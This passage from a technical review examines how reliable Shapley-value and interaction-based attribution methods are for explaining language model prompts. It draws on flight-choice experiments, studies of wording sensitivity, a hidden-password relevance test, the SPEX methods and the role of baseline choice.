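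The comparison is hard to interpret because the uncached values that served as the reference were random. It also measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is a lenient test for lists of positive scores. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 rank three symptoms in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.71.

### Most of the credit for uninformative words

Mohammadi's study first appeared in March 2024, and its current version tests four recent open-weight models. In the main example, a model chooses between Flight A, a five-hour flight for $200, and Flight B, a two-hour flight for $350. Mohammadi divided the prompt into 49 words, values and line breaks, replaced missing words with underscores, and estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

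For Meta's Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times received 11.2 per cent of the credit, measured by absolute Shapley value. The "B" at the end of the instruction to answer with one letter received the largest single score. Across four models and three kinds of product, the median share of credit given to the products' attribute values never exceeded 40.1 per cent.

These shares don't mean that the models ignored the products. When one flight was better in one respect and no worse in the other, every model gave it a probability above 0.9. If all 49 players had scores of the same size, four of them would together get 8.2 per cent. The scores explain the difference between the full prompt and a page of underscores, much of which comes from turning the underscores into a question with two possible answers. An auditor who wants to know whether the price affects the choice should compare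 prompts with different prices. Raising Flight A's price to $350 lowered its log-odds by 3.25, taking its probability from 0.438 to about 0.03.

More troubling, a Shapley value can be small for text that has a strong effect in the full prompt. The price of Flight B had a Shapley value of −0.03, but deleting it from the full prompt changed the log-odds by 1.50. In another model, Gemma 4 12B, adding the sentence "You are a consumer" lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, though the sentence received only 1 per cent of the credit. Averaging over prompts with most of their words missing can hide a strong effect in the only prompt anyone will use. Mohammadi therefore reports three numbers for each word: its Shapley value, its effect when added alone to the underscores, and its effect when removed from the full prompt.

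The grouping of words also made a large difference. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share of prices and travel times was 19.1 per cent with 49 players, 40.8 per cent with ten phrases as players, and 64.7 per cent when all the other words formed a single player. When the replacement for missing words or the scale of the output changed, the median share stayed between 16.4 and 24.6 per cent. This result covers only one summary number for one model, so it doesn't contradict the evidence from Gemma-2b that replacements can change which attribution method looks best.

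### Sensitivity to wording

Mohammadi also treated ten small edits as players, such as writing "Option" instead of "Flight" or a semicolon instead of a comma. Every combination of these edits is a complete question, so this is stronger evidence than prompts full of underscores. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than a $150 change in price on half of the 16 flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit on three quarters of the questions.

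The effect of one word could depend on the other edits. Inserting "only" before Flight A's price raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing that flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Across all 1,024 wordings, it raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. The average effect was almost zero, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the word. Even adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability by the same amount as "only" had. This sensitivity is therefore a property of the model rather than an error in the scores, but it limits how far a score for one wording applies to another.

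*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, June 2026) suggests that scores don't transfer between models either. Malmqvist put combinations drawn from 100 adjectives into instructions for five models and recorded whether they answered exam questions correctly. The rankings of the adjectives by influence correlated at 0.44 between two OpenAI models, but only 0.12 between Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B and −0.04 between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. For Phi-3 and Llama, the rankings on a second set of exam questions were also unrelated to those on the first.

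Sampling noise could explain much of this. Malmqvist estimated 100 scores for each question from only 200 combinations, each marked simply as producing a right or wrong answer. Averaging over 285 questions reduces the noise, but two noisy rankings can look unrelated even if the models respond alike. Repeating the calculation for the same model with new combinations would show how high a correlation to expect. Malmqvist reports that the ten most influential adjectives for each model all had statistically significant effects, but selected and tested them on the same data. For Phi-3, those ten accounted for 13 per cent of the total influence, hardly more than the 10 per cent expected if all adjectives were equally influential.

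Malmqvist reports that 9 of 25 scores changed sign when the prompt asked the model to act as an expert with a given quality instead of just naming the quality, although the table of results marks ten. Many of these changes are tiny. For GPT-4o-mini, the score for "academic" went from −0.006 to 0.003, and a single question out of 285 accounts for 0.0035. Mohammadi's results are more convincing on this point because they come from exact probabilities.

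### A message hidden in irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues planted a cue by hiding a password in a long irrelevant text. They asked for the password at the end and checked that the model answered correctly. They then measured how much of the credit went to the parts that should matter: the general instructions, the password message and the question. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, an older model. Their own method, ABO, adjusts the model's attention to each token and searches for the adjustments that make the answer most likely.

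| Length in tokens | Equal credit for every token | TokenSHAP | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 17.7% | 41.8% |
| 2,000 | 3.8% | 14.8% | 31.7% |
| 3,000 | 2.5% | 9.9% | 25.5% |
| 4,000 | 1.9% | 5.2% | 18.8% |

TokenSHAP gave almost 95 per cent of the credit to irrelevant text when the prompt was 4,000 tokens long. The relevant tokens still scored nearly three times as high as the irrelevant ones on average, so they might stand out in a ranking, but small errors on thousands of tokens can add up to most of the total. Any feasible sample covers a negligible fraction of the possible token combinations, so sampling error is probably a large part of the problem. Exact Shapley values might do much better, but nobody can compute them for a prompt of this length.

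The comparison with ABO slightly favours ABO, because its formula penalises giving weight to many tokens and the test rewards concentrated scores. The test also assumes that the irrelevant text has no influence, which is unlikely to be exactly true because invisible characters can change an answer's probability. Removing the irrelevant text and measuring the change in the password's probability would show how much influence the text has.

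### Parts that work only together

In the meeting prompt, no part can produce the answer alone. Let q, a and b be 1 when the question, the first statement and the second statement are present, and 0 when they are missing. The probability of "Tuesday" is then

v = qa + qb − qab.

Every term is an interaction between parts of the prompt. If an auditor gives each part one number and predicts v by adding up the numbers of the parts present, the best choice of numbers explains only 73 per cent of the variance in v over the eight possible prompts. The numbers leave out the fact that the statements can replace each other and that neither has any effect without the question.

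*SPEX* (2025) searches directly for the few interactions between parts of a prompt that matter most. It runs the model on a planned set of prompts with missing parts and identifies these interactions using techniques from the theory of error-correcting codes. It can handle more than 1,000 inputs, but it may fail if the output depends on many interactions, and it can require too many runs when the model is slow or expensive.

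*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same inputs, as qab comes with qa and qb in the formula above. The method therefore fits decision trees to the model's outputs for incomplete prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, and it reproduces the model's outputs 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that score inputs one at a time.

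This shows that interactions matter for predicting how the models respond to missing parts. Like the deletion tests on words, it doesn't show that the method represents missing parts sensibly. For questions that require facts from several documents, researchers compared SPEX's results with evidence that people had marked. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these people marked a plain set of words, whereas SPEX reports combinations. The comparison can therefore confirm that SPEX found relevant words, but it can hardly confirm that SPEX combined them correctly.

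### What the axioms leave open

Chen and Guo (July 2026) argue in *Shapley in Context* that baseline Shapley values give reliable explanations of financial text because they satisfy the right axioms. Chen and Guo add requirements from financial knowledge to the usual axioms. For example, a phrase must not get a negative value if replacing the baseline phrase with it never lowers the model's score, whatever the other words are. They prove that baseline Shapley values meet this requirement.

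Their example uses FinBERT, a small model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. It gives 0.94 to a sentence reporting strong quarterly earnings and −0.04 to a neutral baseline sentence about an annual financial statement. The Shapley values divide the difference of 0.98 into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". These values are plausible, and they can be computed exactly because there are only three phrases.

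Chen and Guo chose the baseline by hand, and the axioms don't determine which one to choose. Their baseline sentence has nothing in place of "strong". If it had contained "excellent" there, "strong" would probably have received a value near zero or below it, and all the axioms would still hold. The proof shows that the method divides the difference between two sentences consistently, but not that this is the difference a regulator or investor wants explained.

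In the meeting prompt, suppose the auditor replaces a missing statement with one that gives Friday as the day, instead of deleting it, and the model always follows the first statement it reads. The answer is then "Tuesday" only if the first statement and the question are both present. The Shapley values are 1/2 for the first statement, 0 for the second and 1/2 for the question. Deletion gave 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Both sets satisfy every Shapley axiom for the same model and prompt. They differ because deletion tests how the answer depends on having the fact at all, and substituting a conflicting day tests which copy the model follows.

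Agreement with financial knowledge doesn't show that a Shapley value is correct either. If the model had learned to treat "strong" as bad news, the correct value for that word would be negative. Chen and Guo's requirement allows for this because it applies only when the model responds in the expected direction.

### Tables and time series written as prompts

A language model can also forecast from a table row or a list of past values written in its prompt. No published test appears to check whether permutation importance or SHAP finds a known lag planted in such a series. The closest evidence comes from the symptoms in llmSHAP and the prices in Mohammadi's flight questions.

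Values in a prompt's data fields are easier to replace than words in ordinary text, because an auditor can swap Tuesday's load for the load from another week and the prompt will still be grammatical. This makes permutation importance and marginal SHAP easy to apply, but the replacements can still create impossible combinations of values. Such combinations distort the scores of random forests, and whether they also distort those of language models can so far only be inferred. Near-duplicate lags may also swap ranks when a language model is retrained, but this too is an inference, since the only evidence from language models concerns attention weights in DistilBERT, a small model.

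Experiments on language models have directly shown that scores can depend on how the auditor represents missing words and groups the remaining words, and that an average near zero can hide a strong effect. Random output and sensitivity to wording add problems that an ordinary load forecaster doesn't have, because it returns the same forecast for the same input and receives no instructions. Interactions between inputs occur in every kind of network, but they are hard to avoid in a prompt, where the question and the data are useless without each other.

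To test Shapley values with a planted lag, researchers could prompt the model with many series in which each value depends on the one five steps earlier, and first check that it forecasts them well. They could then swap the value at that lag with one from another series, treating the whole number as one player even if it spans several tokens. To separate the effect of the lag from the effects of phrasing and chance, they could repeat the swaps under several wordings of the instructions and compare the model's probabilities instead of single answers.
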